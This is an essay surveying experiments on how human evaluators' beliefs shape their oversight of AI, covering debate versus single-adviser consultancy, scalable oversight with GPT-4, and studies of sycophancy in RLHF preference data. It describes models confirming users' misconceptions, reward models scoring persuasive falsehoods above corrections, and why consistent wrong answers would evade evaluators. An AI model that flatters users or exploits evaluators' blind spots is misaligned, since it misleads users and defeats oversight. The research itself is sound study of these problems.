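When people reject more of the arguments they dislike, they will reject more flawed ones, but that doesn't show they have found the flaws. Suppose evaluators see 100 clean and 100 flawed rationales and report errors at the rates in the moral-verdict experiment. They would report errors in about 46 flawed rationales and 4 clean ones when the verdicts match the labels, and in about 69 flawed and 27 clean ones when the verdicts reverse the labels. Reversing the verdicts leads them to report errors in 50% more of the flawed rationales, but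 the share of their reports that are correct falls from 92% to 72%.

Which of these is better depends on how the reports are used. If a colleague checks every report, finding 23 extra flaws may be worth 23 extra false alarms. If an AI developer uses the reports to decide which reasoning to reward, the false alarms would teach the model to avoid sound arguments for conclusions its evaluators dislike.

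These reports were only yes or no, so even the correct ones may have been right by chance. An evaluator might dislike the verdict and report an error without noticing that the AI had invented a person in the background of the picture. Asking evaluators to point to the faulty step would show how often this happens.

Other cues can affect how people judge flawed arguments but not sound ones. Nahar and colleagues found this with source labels on news comments. People rated fallacious comments 1.47 points lower than sound ones without a label, 1.28 points lower with an AI label, and only 0.42 points lower with a human label. The human label therefore seems to have made people overlook fallacies, whereas a verdict that people probably agreed with made them more generous to all reasoning.

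### Moving towards an unwelcome conclusion

People often change their minds when an AI argues against what they believe. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory, responding to each person's evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. Belief fell much less among people who talked to the AI about something unrelated.

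A professional fact-checker judged nearly all of a sample of the AI's claims to be true, so the experiment mostly tested sound arguments for unwelcome conclusions. It shows that firm believers don't reject all such arguments. It doesn't show whether they would have noticed bad arguments from the AI, or how easily they would have accepted arguments for their own side.

In the fact-checking and opinion tasks in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people switched to the AI's opposing view in 21.0% of cases, and in 28.7% they held their original view more strongly after the AI confirmed it. These figures don't show that confirmation had the stronger effect, because they are shares of all cases and so depend on how often the AI agreed, and because strengthening a belief is a smaller step than reversing one.

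*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a much broader test with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including investing, forecasting the stock market and dividing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger a substantial amount or sending little or nothing. Some then talked to an AI before deciding, and others decided without it.

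The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet talking to it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the AI would push people further apart. It probably brought them closer because even biased advice can be informative. About three in eight of the AI's arguments still opposed the person's leaning, and people are less likely to have already thought of those. On tasks with a correct answer, the AI made people's decisions slightly more accurate.

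When the researchers instructed the AI to be more sycophantic, people's final decisions converged less, ending up about as far apart as if they had not talked to an AI. Participants also found this version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

Conlon and Schwardmann think their evidence should ease worries about AI systems that confirm what people believe, and it does ease the worry that ordinary chatbots generally push people's decisions to extremes. But participants had only just learned about each decision, and a leaning less than a minute old is probably easier to change than a long-held belief. The researchers also didn't vary whether the AI's arguments were sound, so the results don't show whether people accepted bad arguments for the option they already preferred.

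Their results are compatible with those of Batista and Griffiths. In the number task, people depended almost entirely on the AI for evidence, and a confirming AI showed them only examples that fitted their guess. Conlon and Schwardmann's AI favoured one side but usually mentioned the other. A chatbot could therefore do some good when it puts the user's side first but still mentions the other, and could do harm when it leaves out everything that might correct the user.

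### Harder checking and larger changes of mind

People can check unwelcome arguments more strictly than welcome ones and still be persuaded by them. Suppose an evaluator thinks a conclusion is 20% likely to be true, and an AI offers five separate arguments for it, two of them flawed. She checks all five carefully and rejects only the two flawed ones. If each argument she accepts doubles the odds that the conclusion is true, her estimate rises to 67%.

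Now suppose she had started at 80%, so that the same conclusion was welcome. She reads the five arguments less critically and accepts them all, including the two flawed ones, and her belief rises to 99%. This is a rise of 19 percentage points, compared with 47 when the conclusion was unwelcome, because she started closer to certainty. Someone who looked only at her beliefs would conclude that she was much more open to the unwelcome conclusion, even though she accepted the flawed arguments only when the conclusion was welcome.

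## How do evaluators' beliefs affect their oversight of a more capable AI?

Someone who oversees a more capable AI system has to judge answers that she could not have worked out herself. Suppose an AI tells an evaluator with no legal training that a court would admit a piece of hearsay. She can't compare this with her own knowledge of the law, so she has to go by how convincing the reasoning seems, what she can look up and what she already believes. Researchers call the problem of making such judgments reliable scalable oversight. Recchia and colleagues studied it with people who believed that the AI was usually right. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied people who already had views on the subject, which was COVID-19. (They are a different team from the Rahman and colleagues who ran the stock-ranking experiment.)

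### Beating the model without checking it

Bowman and colleagues (2022) reported that people who answered hard questions while talking to a language model did better than people alone or the model alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, and the researchers suggested that these tactics had helped.

Recchia and colleagues point to a strategy that doesn't require evaluating the model's arguments, which is to answer the questions you know and copy the model on the rest. Suppose an evaluator faces 100 two-choice questions. She knows the answers to 40 and guesses on the others, so she gets about 70 right alone. The model gets 75% right, both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't. If she answers her 40 herself and copies the model on the other 60, she gets 40 + 45 = 85 right. Now suppose a better model knows everything she knows and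 gets 55 of the other 60 right. The same strategy gives her 95, which is also the model's own score, and she catches none of its mistakes because they are all on questions she doesn't know.

Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this strategy in the transcripts of the 2022 experiment. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In Bowman and colleagues' replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In the original data, participants were most accurate when they did not consult the model at all, as we would expect if they skipped it on questions they could already answer.

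But people probably also send more messages about harder questions, and they might have done even worse on those without the conversation. The strategy also doesn't explain the other half of the 2022 result, which came from a reading test called QuALITY. Participants had five minutes to answer questions about stories too long to read in that time, so they could rarely have known the answers already. They still beat the model, and their accuracy was unrelated to the number of messages they sent. The reanalysis therefore shows only that people could have made the gain on factual questions without checking the model's reasoning.

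### Showing arguments for both answers

For a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that laypeople were unlikely to know the answers to, so that the strategy would gain them little. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. They gave a probability for each answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked without using the internet, then gave their probabilities again. They spent about seven minutes on a typical question. The model was GPT-3.5, although Recchia and colleagues call it GPT-4 in parts of the paper's extended version. When the researchers asked it the questions directly, the model got exactly three of each person's four right.

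Anyone who copied the model's direct answers would have scored 75%. Participants started at 55% and finished at 71%. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, but the overall scores imply that they lost more than this by departing from the model, missing about 100 of the 576 questions that it had got right.

Oversight also contributed little to some of the 72 successes. In 20 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, even though it had earlier given the wrong one. In another 12, participants accidentally chose the opposite of what they meant, learned nothing useful, already knew the answer or looked it up against the rules. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the model's mistakes, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the answer from what it told them.

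Half of the participants first read two short arguments by the model, one for each answer. The idea comes from older research in which people showed less confirmation bias when they explicitly considered the opposite view. Participants who read the arguments finished with 73% accuracy, and the others with 69%. Only the second figure was significantly below the model's 75%, but accuracy did not improve significantly more in one group than in the other.

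The arguments did reduce deference. A person who started at 50% would have ended up about 74% sure of the model's answer after seeing both arguments, and 83% sure without them. The reduction did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, which suggests that people became more cautious in general more than they became better at spotting mistakes. However, people who had seen both arguments were more often right when the model was wrong, and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss when it was right. They had not planned that comparison, so the result is only a promising lead. They report that Kenton and colleagues (2024) found a similar advantage with weak AI judges, but those judges did worse when the stronger model was right.

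### Twenty minutes of research

Evaluators had better conditions in the main experiment. The 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks for at least $840. They used the slider three times per question: before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. In one case they had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and GPT-4 suggested looking up the two verbs that differed. But for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a layperson towards the right answer.

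The suggestions made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without, close to the 75% that people would have scored by copying GPT-4. Open consultancy is hard to beat because the AI picks its own answer, so an evaluator who copies it scores as well as the AI does. In ordinary consultancy, researchers tell the AI which answer to defend and make it wrong half of the time, so copying it scores only 50%. Roger, who introduced the term "open consultancy" in 2024, had in mind an even harder test in which developers also train the AI to convince the evaluator, which Recchia and colleagues did not do. When they published, they knew of no public test with human judges and a frontier model in which any method of oversight had beaten open consultancy.

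An accuracy of 74% doesn't by itself show that people deferred, because ten other freelancers who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers averaged 73%. The confidence ratings are more informative. Recchia and colleagues' averages imply that a freelancer who started out 50% sure of GPT-4's answer and had no research suggestions would have ended up about 88% sure when it was right and 78% sure when it was wrong. With the suggestions, the figures would have been about 85% and 78%. So the suggestions seem to have lowered people's trust in right answers without changing their trust in wrong ones.

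Scores also varied much less among the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the ten who worked alone. Two of those ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who saw the answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the group who worked alone was small and not randomly assigned. But GPT-4's answers seem to have raised the weaker researchers' scores and lowered those of the better ones.

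### Did people favour evidence for the AI's answer?

Recchia and colleagues infer confirmation bias from how people's confidence changed during the research. Between their second and third confidence ratings, people became surer of GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The researchers think people may have grown more confident whenever they found support for any claim GPT-4 made, whether or not that claim settled the question.

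The freelancers did have some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since they moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. Finding nothing against an answer is also some evidence for it, but how much depends on how likely the search was to turn up a mistake if there was one. The table shows two invented evaluators who both start 75% sure of an AI's answer and then look for a contradiction.

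| | Thorough search | Weak search |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a contradiction when the AI is wrong | 60% | 15% |
| Seems to find one when the AI is right | 10% | 10% |
| Justified confidence after finding none | 87% | 76% |
| Justified confidence after finding one | 33% | 67% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers | 55% | 75% |

An evaluator can reasonably become much more confident in an answer that survives a thorough search, even if the answer is wrong. But a thorough search lowers her average confidence in wrong answers, because she catches many of them. A weak search hardly changes her confidence. Under Bayes' rule, evaluators who know how good their searches are should never expect searching to raise their average confidence in the AI's wrong answers.

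The freelancers' confidence in wrong answers rose, so something probably went wrong, but not necessarily because they favoured the AI. Suppose the evaluator who did the weak search thinks she did the thorough one. In 85% of the cases where the AI is wrong, she finds nothing and becomes 87% sure the AI is right. In the other 15%, her confidence drops to 33%. Her average confidence in wrong answers rises from 75% to 79%, even though she treats evidence for and against the AI alike and her only mistake is overrating her own research.

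The freelancers' written comments fit this explanation well. Recchia and colleagues say that people commonly grew more confident when they found nothing that specifically contradicted GPT-4. One freelancer, having found no such information about a medical condition, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Another, struggling with a legal question, admitted to leaning towards GPT-4's answer because AI is right more often than not. Such deference doesn't require misreading the evidence.

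The instructions may also have raised people's confidence in wrong answers. In the first wave, the researchers told people who had finished early to spend the remaining time checking specific claims in GPT-4's answer. This resembles the 2-4-6 task, where people test only examples that fit their guess. Many of the claims in a wrong answer can be true, so checking them one by one may repeatedly reassure people. The second wave had no such instruction and offered $15 for each right answer, but confidence in wrong answers still rose.

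Two other explanations have little to do with the research itself. People may have been too cautious when they first read GPT-4's answer, and then moved closer to the confidence justified by its record. There were also only 12 wrong answers, and on some of those questions the easiest sources to find may mislead anyone. Researchers could check how people who never saw GPT-4's answers did on the same 12 questions. If they made the same mistakes, the sources would be a more likely cause than trust in the AI.

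### One adviser or two on COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans and recruited 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. These judges assessed specific factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. They said whether the claim was true and how confident they were, discussed it for three rounds with one or two AI advisers, and answered again.

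The advisers were copies of GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. In 448 discussions, a single adviser defended an answer assigned by the researchers, which was right about half the time. In another 448, two advisers defended opposite answers and attacked each other's arguments, a method called debate. The researchers gave the advisers both reliable and misleading sources to cite, but the judges could not read the sources themselves.

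| Judges' accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, one adviser | 63% | 56% |
| Mainstream, two advisers | 64% | 71% |
| Sceptical, one adviser | 59% | 64% |
| Sceptical, two advisers | 62% | 69% |

Both groups improved by about 7 points when two advisers debated. With a single adviser, the sceptics improved by 5 points, but the mainstream judges got worse by more than 7. Mainstream judges therefore ended 15.2 points higher with debate than with a single adviser. Among sceptics, the gap was only 4.7 points and was not statistically significant.

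The table shows that debate helped the two groups equally, which counts against Rahman and colleagues' suggestion that mainstream judges benefited especially from hearing competing evidence. We still need to explain why a single adviser misled the mainstream judges. The next table shows how often judges with one adviser ended up giving the adviser's answer.

| Single adviser | Mainstream | Sceptical |
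|---|---|---|
| Agrees with judge, and is right | 91% | 88% |
| Agrees with judge, and is wrong | 91% | 72% |
| Contradicts judge, and is right | 78% | 72% |
| Contradicts judge, and is wrong | 61% | 39% |

The mainstream judges corrected 31 answers when an adviser rightly contradicted them, and so did the sceptics. But the mainstream judges gave up 46 right answers when an adviser wrongly contradicted them, while the sceptics gave up 25. If anything, the mainstream judges resisted too little, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance. The mainstream judges may have been more willing to believe an adviser that cited sources and sounded scientific, while the sceptics may have distrusted it, but the experiment didn't measure trust. The difference between the groups could also be chance, since the test of whether debate's advantage depended on a judge's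 views was not significant (p = 0.13).

The second row of that table is the worrying one for oversight, because mainstream judges kept their own mistakes in 39 of the 43 discussions in which the adviser repeated them. The experiment had no discussions without an adviser, so we can't tell how many of those mistakes judges would have kept without false confirmation.

Mainstream judges also corrected about as many wrong first answers after a debate (36 of 83) as after talking to one adviser (35 of 83). But debate made them less likely to abandon right answers, which they did in 20 of 149 cases after a debate and 52 of 144 after talking to one adviser. Among judges of either kind who were very confident and wrong, debate changed 33% of answers and a single adviser 42%, though this difference was not significant. So the experiment gives no sign that debate works better than a single adviser on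 firmly held false beliefs, where an improvement would be most useful.

Debate did have a better effect on judges' confidence. Mainstream judges who began and ended with the wrong answer became 10 points more confident after a debate, compared with 20 after talking to one adviser.

The comparison between one adviser and two was also not randomised. All the judges worked with one adviser first. The researchers then chose 51 of the 68 for the debates, partly for engaging thoughtfully and explaining their reasoning well. These judges had practice and were probably more careful than those left out. Their accuracy before each debate was only slightly higher than before the earlier discussions, so they don't seem to have known much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

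The groups' names can also mislead. Before any advice, sceptics were nearly as accurate as mainstream judges, perhaps because general views about vaccines have little bearing on whether men develop more antibodies than women, another of the claims. A judge's first answer to a claim is a better measure of prior belief than their assigned group. A later version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of claims about climate change and reports a 4 to 10% advantage for debate across the two topics.

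### When a second opinion is worth having

Debate's advantage over a single adviser depends on how often that adviser is wrong. Across both groups, judges with one adviser reached the right answer in 84% of discussions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. (The corresponding figures in Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment are about 82% and 38%, which is close for such different tasks.) If the adviser had been right 75% of the time, like GPT-4, the same rates would have given an accuracy of about 72%, slightly higher than the 70% that judges reached after debates.

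On these figures, debate is more accurate only if the single adviser is right less than about 70% of the time. This assumes judges would treat a more reliable adviser the same way, but they would probably trust it more if they knew its record.

This may also explain why the two groups of researchers got opposite results for how accurate people's probabilities were. A Brier score measures the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. In Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment, people who saw arguments for both answers had a worse score (0.376) than those who did not (0.329). In the COVID-19 experiment, scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debates and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after discussions with one adviser. People lose accuracy when they doubt a source that is right three quarters of the time, but almost none when the source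 is right only half of the time.

To find out whether its evaluators improve on the AI's own judgment, an organisation should measure their accuracy separately on the cases where the AI is wrong. Overall accuracy can hide a large improvement on those cases, and it can be high even for evaluators who never look for mistakes.

### AI judges with borrowed beliefs

In a second study, Rahman and colleagues replaced the human judges with GPT-4o and told it to imitate them. Each AI judge received a real participant's age, politics, education and other characteristics, and that person's answers to questions about COVID-19. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time when the advisers knew whom the judge was imitating, and 77.3% when they did not. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time when it was not imitating anyone, about the same as the human judges' 70.1%.

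Rahman and colleagues conclude that AI judges with human-like identities could be useful for overseeing advanced AI. They may be right, but it is unclear why imitating a person, including people with mistaken beliefs, should make GPT-4o more accurate. GPT-4o had probably also learned a lot about COVID-19 in training, so it may have recognised some answers without judging the arguments.

The results are weaker evidence of how people's beliefs affect their judgment. After debates, the imitations gave the same answer as the human judges 66% of the time. That is only slightly more than the 61% or so expected from two judges with accuracies of 78.5% and 70.1% whose mistakes were unrelated. GPT-4o without an identity agreed with the human judges 68% of the time, compared with about 58% if their mistakes had been unrelated. So after debates, giving the AI judge a person's beliefs made it more accurate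 but didn't make its answers more like that person's. In discussions with a single adviser, it did raise agreement with the human judges, from 52% to 65%.

### Untested combinations

Neither group of researchers varied the quality of the reasoning separately from the answer or scored judges on whether they noticed bad reasons for a right answer.

Recchia and colleagues also told everyone that GPT-4 was usually right. To measure the effect of this belief, they would need to show the same answers to other people and tell them, for example, that the AI was right only half the time. Rahman and colleagues used judges with strong views but assigned each adviser a position, so an adviser was no more likely to share a judge's mistake than to contradict it. Outside the laboratory, an AI may share its evaluator's mistakes and have earned her trust. None of these experiments tested evaluators who both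 held strong beliefs about the subject and trusted an AI that chose its own answers.

Recchia and colleagues add that an AI's answer can bias evaluators who have only guessed what it will be. An evaluator checking whether a powerful model is safe can expect the model's answer to be that it is safe. If the model has been reliable on everything else, she may lean towards that conclusion before she starts. To imitate this, the researchers suggest that future experiments show evaluators the AI's answer before testing a method such as debate.

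These experiments also used old AI systems, versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from 2023 and 2024. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes on the same questions, so evaluators would have better reason to trust it and less practice at catching its mistakes. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to find. Many of the people who corrected GPT-3.5 did so because it contradicted itself when questioned, and Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose wrong answers are consistent.

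## Do raters' beliefs tilt preference data towards confirming falsehoods?

In the oversight experiments, an evaluator who accepted a wrong answer affected the score on one question. Raters' choices help train a model, so a misconception among raters could spread to the model's many users. Raters can reward falsehoods for two different reasons, though writers on sycophancy often treat this as a single process.

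Suppose a user writes, "I buy organic because the farmers don't use pesticides. Is it worth the money?" One response agrees that this is a good reason to buy organic, and another explains that organic farmers do use some pesticides. A polite rater who knows the facts may still choose the agreeable response because the correction seems pedantic, and so reward agreement with the user's belief. A rater who shares the user's mistake may choose the same response out of self-agreement, because it matches what he already believes.

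Now suppose the user correctly says that organic farmers use some pesticides, and one of the responses wrongly contradicts this. The polite rater again sides with the user and this time rewards the accurate response, while the mistaken rater follows his own belief and rewards the false correction. Polite raters therefore teach a model to agree with whoever is asking, whereas mistaken raters teach it their misconceptions, which it may repeat to users who know better.

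To tell politeness from self-agreement, researchers need to know the rater's own belief as well as the one expressed in the prompt. If the rater wrote the prompt, the two beliefs will usually be the same, so politeness and self-agreement will favour the same response.

### What 15,000 choices reward

The best-known evidence that people prefer responses that agree with them comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful response in each pair. They then used GPT-4 to compare the responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite, or more in agreement with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs".

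The researchers used these comparisons to predict the crowdworkers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that best fits the crowdworkers' choices, and σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)) turns the total into a probability. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time on comparisons the researchers had held back, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data was.

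If two responses do not differ, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. No single feature changed this by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of raters' choices, although an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful responses.

The importance of a 6-point effect depends on how much raters reward truthfulness. If agreement and truthfulness each had a 6-point effect, they would cancel out whenever one response confirmed a user's mistake and the other corrected it, and raters would choose the false response half of the time.

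The analysis doesn't show that raters like falsehoods, however. A response that fits a user's preferences may be better for that user, such as a vegetarian recipe for a vegetarian. Users are also right about many things, so responses that match their beliefs will often be true. The formula is supposed to separate the effect of agreement from the effect of truthfulness, but GPT-4 must have misjudged the truthfulness of some responses. In those cases, the formula may have attributed raters' preference for a true response to its agreement with their beliefs.

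The dataset also does not record what the crowdworkers believed. If they chose responses that matched the user's views, they may have done so out of politeness or because they shared those views.

### 266 misconceptions

Sharma and colleagues also tested directly whether people prefer a convincing falsehood to a correction. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from existing sources and half from GPT-4, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt, they prepared one response that agreed with the user and one that explained the mistake. The agreeing response was unusually persuasive because they used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 versions.

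Five crowdworkers judged each pair without access to the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less often for the misconceptions that Sharma and colleagues classed as harder. The researchers expected the crowdworkers' judgments to be more reliable because they had not written the prompts and were not the people who supposedly held the misconceptions.

Some crowdworkers probably shared some of the misconceptions, but the researchers did not ask them. A crowdworker who chose the false response may have already believed it, found its argument convincing, or thought it was kinder to the user.

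The difficulty levels can't substitute for the missing data on beliefs, because the researchers based them on estimates by Claude 2, an Anthropic language model, of how probable each misconception was. The easiest of the eight levels includes "climate change is a hoax" and "organic farming does not use pesticides". Claude 2 rated both very unlikely, but crowdworkers probably didn't believe them in equal numbers.

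The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the same responses. It scored the false response above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. The false response usually scored below a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time. Part of the apparent preference for false responses may therefore be a preference for fuller answers.

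### When agreement is appropriate

To find out whether raters reward agreement with false claims, researchers have to know which claims are false. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used a language model to judge the claims in users' prompts and to place each response on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging a claim to explicitly endorsing it.

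They applied this to hh-rlhf and two other datasets. On the website Chatbot Arena, people put questions to two anonymous models and vote for the response they prefer. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries each chose the best of four responses, which the researchers split into pairs. They measured raters' taste for agreement as a gap:

gap = P(preferred response is more agreeable) − P(preferred response is less agreeable)

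The table shows the gap in percentage points for all claims and for some particular kinds.

| Claim in the prompt | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

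Raters' preference for agreement is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. In hh-rlhf, raters clearly favoured agreement with valid claims but barely favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters generally prefer agreement.

Chatbot Arena fits this conclusion less well. Its largest gap in the table, 23.4 points, is for invalid moral claims, where agreement does the most obvious harm. In one of the researchers' examples of a moral prompt, a tenant plans to punish a negligent landlord by posting reviews from several accounts, and a model that agrees is helping with fraud. The exact figure may not be reliable, because the category may have only slightly more than 100 comparisons, the researchers' threshold for reporting one. At that size, chance alone could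 move the gap by 10 points or more.

Even in Community Alignment, American annotators seem to have rewarded agreement more when the user was wrong. The gap was 10.1 points for invalid factual claims and only 3.4 for valid ones. But the larger figure comes from 375 pairs, which represent only about 125 choices between four responses, so chance may explain part of it too.

### Two kinds of mistake

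Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted how often a response agreed when it should have objected. The gaps were only 2.3 points in hh-rlhf, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. The gaps were small mainly because both responses made this mistake, or neither did, in at least 80% of pairs, and such pairs don't show whether raters prefer responses that make it.

The next table, calculated from the study's figures, covers the remaining pairs. It shows how often raters chose the response with the mistake when the other response didn't make it. It also includes the opposite mistake, in which a response objects to something the user got right.

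| Raters chose the response that… | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrongly agreed | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| wrongly objected | 41% | 26% | 39% |

Raters who only wanted accurate answers would have avoided both responses that wrongly objected and responses that wrongly agreed. In all three datasets, the actual raters tended to avoid only the responses that wrongly objected, and in hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena they chose the wrongly agreeing response more than half of the time. This supports the original explanation more than the small gaps suggest.

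Either reason for favouring agreement could produce this pattern. A polite rater dislikes even justified objections, and a rater who shares the user's mistaken beliefs thinks every objection to them is wrong.

The pattern may also be partly an artefact of the language model that judged the responses. When the researchers compared its verdicts with their own majority judgments on 299 responses, 24 differed, and in each case the model had marked wrongful agreement where the researchers saw none. If it did the same in the preference data, some of the supposedly wrong responses were fine and raters were right to choose them. Two other language models regraded many of the pairs. Their verdicts on individual responses often differed from the original judge's, but still showed positive overall gaps in all three datasets.

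The two responses in a pair can differ in other ways too. On Chatbot Arena they usually come from different models, and a model that writes well may also be more agreeable. People who chose it for its style would then seem to have chosen it for agreeing with them.

### Warmth and false premises

Raters may also reward a pleasant manner more than agreement about the facts. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied what they call social sycophancy, the tendency to protect a user's self-image. They took 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets and compared the preferred responses with the rejected ones.

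The preferred responses offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language. But they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation, which is the measure closest to confirming a falsehood. A model trained on these choices might learn to express sympathy without learning to agree with the user.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues say a later version of this work covers four datasets. In their summary, preferred responses again showed more social sycophancy, but the differences were small.

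### How much of the original explanation survives

If raters' choices were the main source of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic when developers train them on preference data. Yang, Zehr and colleagues checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), using three models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They gave every copy three sycophancy tests.

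Before preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate examples of good responses. After that stage, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

One of the tests, especially relevant to confirming falsehoods, measures how often a model gives up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user insists on a wrong one. Preference training raised this rate from 60.5% to 63.8% in OLMo 3 but lowered it by 5 to 6 percentage points in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3. The clearest increase was on a different test, which measures how often models echo users' opinions on politics, philosophy and language technology. Preference training raised Tülu 3's rate on that test from 84.8% to 92.0%.

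These results make it hard to argue that raters' preferences are the main reason models are sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues claimed only that preferences were partly responsible, and noted that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before it was trained against a reward model.

The results are weaker evidence about human raters than they seem, because AI systems often make the preference judgments used to train open models. The results also don't rule out that people's beliefs could have influenced the models earlier in training, when people write or select the examples that models imitate.

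The evidence supports only a modest claim, that raters in some datasets lean towards agreement and don't reliably reject it when it is wrong. This could still matter, because training can amplify a small lean under some conditions. But none of the evidence so far shows whose belief raters were rewarding.

### What raters themselves believe

Research on crowdsourced fact-checking and labelling comes closer to measuring the effect of raters' beliefs. In *Crowdsourcing Truthfulness* (2020), La Barbera and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge how truthful political statements were. The crowdworkers tended to trust statements that fitted their political views, even when experts had marked them as false.

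*Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (Allen, Martel and Rand, 2022) found partisanship among people who weren't working for a researcher. It examined Birdwatch, a programme in which Twitter users wrote notes on tweets they considered misleading and rated one another's notes. Participants were more likely to write critical notes on tweets by people from the other political side, and they rated notes from that side as less helpful. Rating a note is fairly similar to rating an AI response, since both involve judging an explanation somebody else wrote.

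A rater's bias does not always make the labels worse. In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* (2022), Draws and colleagues found that bias could sometimes make a crowdworker's judgment more accurate. Workers' belief in science and their overconfidence were among the traits that affected their judgments. The workers generally overestimated how truthful statements were, so a bias that made an overly trusting worker more sceptical would be expected to help.

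Raters' beliefs also affect labels that are not about facts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites work by Sap and colleagues showing that annotators' beliefs and identities influence which language they label as toxic.

Political biases may partly cancel out when a dataset has enough raters from both sides, but a misconception that most raters share won't cancel out. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove an influence that pushes most raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same argument about stressful working conditions, which might change how raters judge responses.

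This evidence makes it likely that self-agreement affects preference data, but the size of the effect is unclear. Someone judging a single statement may have only their existing beliefs to go on, whereas a rater comparing a confirming response with a correcting one also reads an explanation of why the belief is wrong. The experiments with conspiracy believers showed that such explanations can change people's minds, so self-agreement may be weaker in preference data than in fact-checking. But it could also be stronger if the confirming response gives the rater new reasons for the belief.

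### When the person who wrote the prompt does the rating

If raters' preference for responses that agree with their own views is an important cause of the lean towards agreement, it should matter who does the rating. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that reward models, and the AI systems trained with them, become more sycophantic when the people who wrote the prompts also rate the responses (author-coupled labelling) than when other people rate them (independent labelling).

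An invented example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose that people who hold a misconception prefer a confirming response to a correcting one 90% of the time. Everyone else prefers it 20% of the time, perhaps because they are polite or find it persuasive. If a share *s* of the raters hold the misconception, the confirming response wins this share of comparisons:

0.9*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) = 0.2 + 0.7*s*

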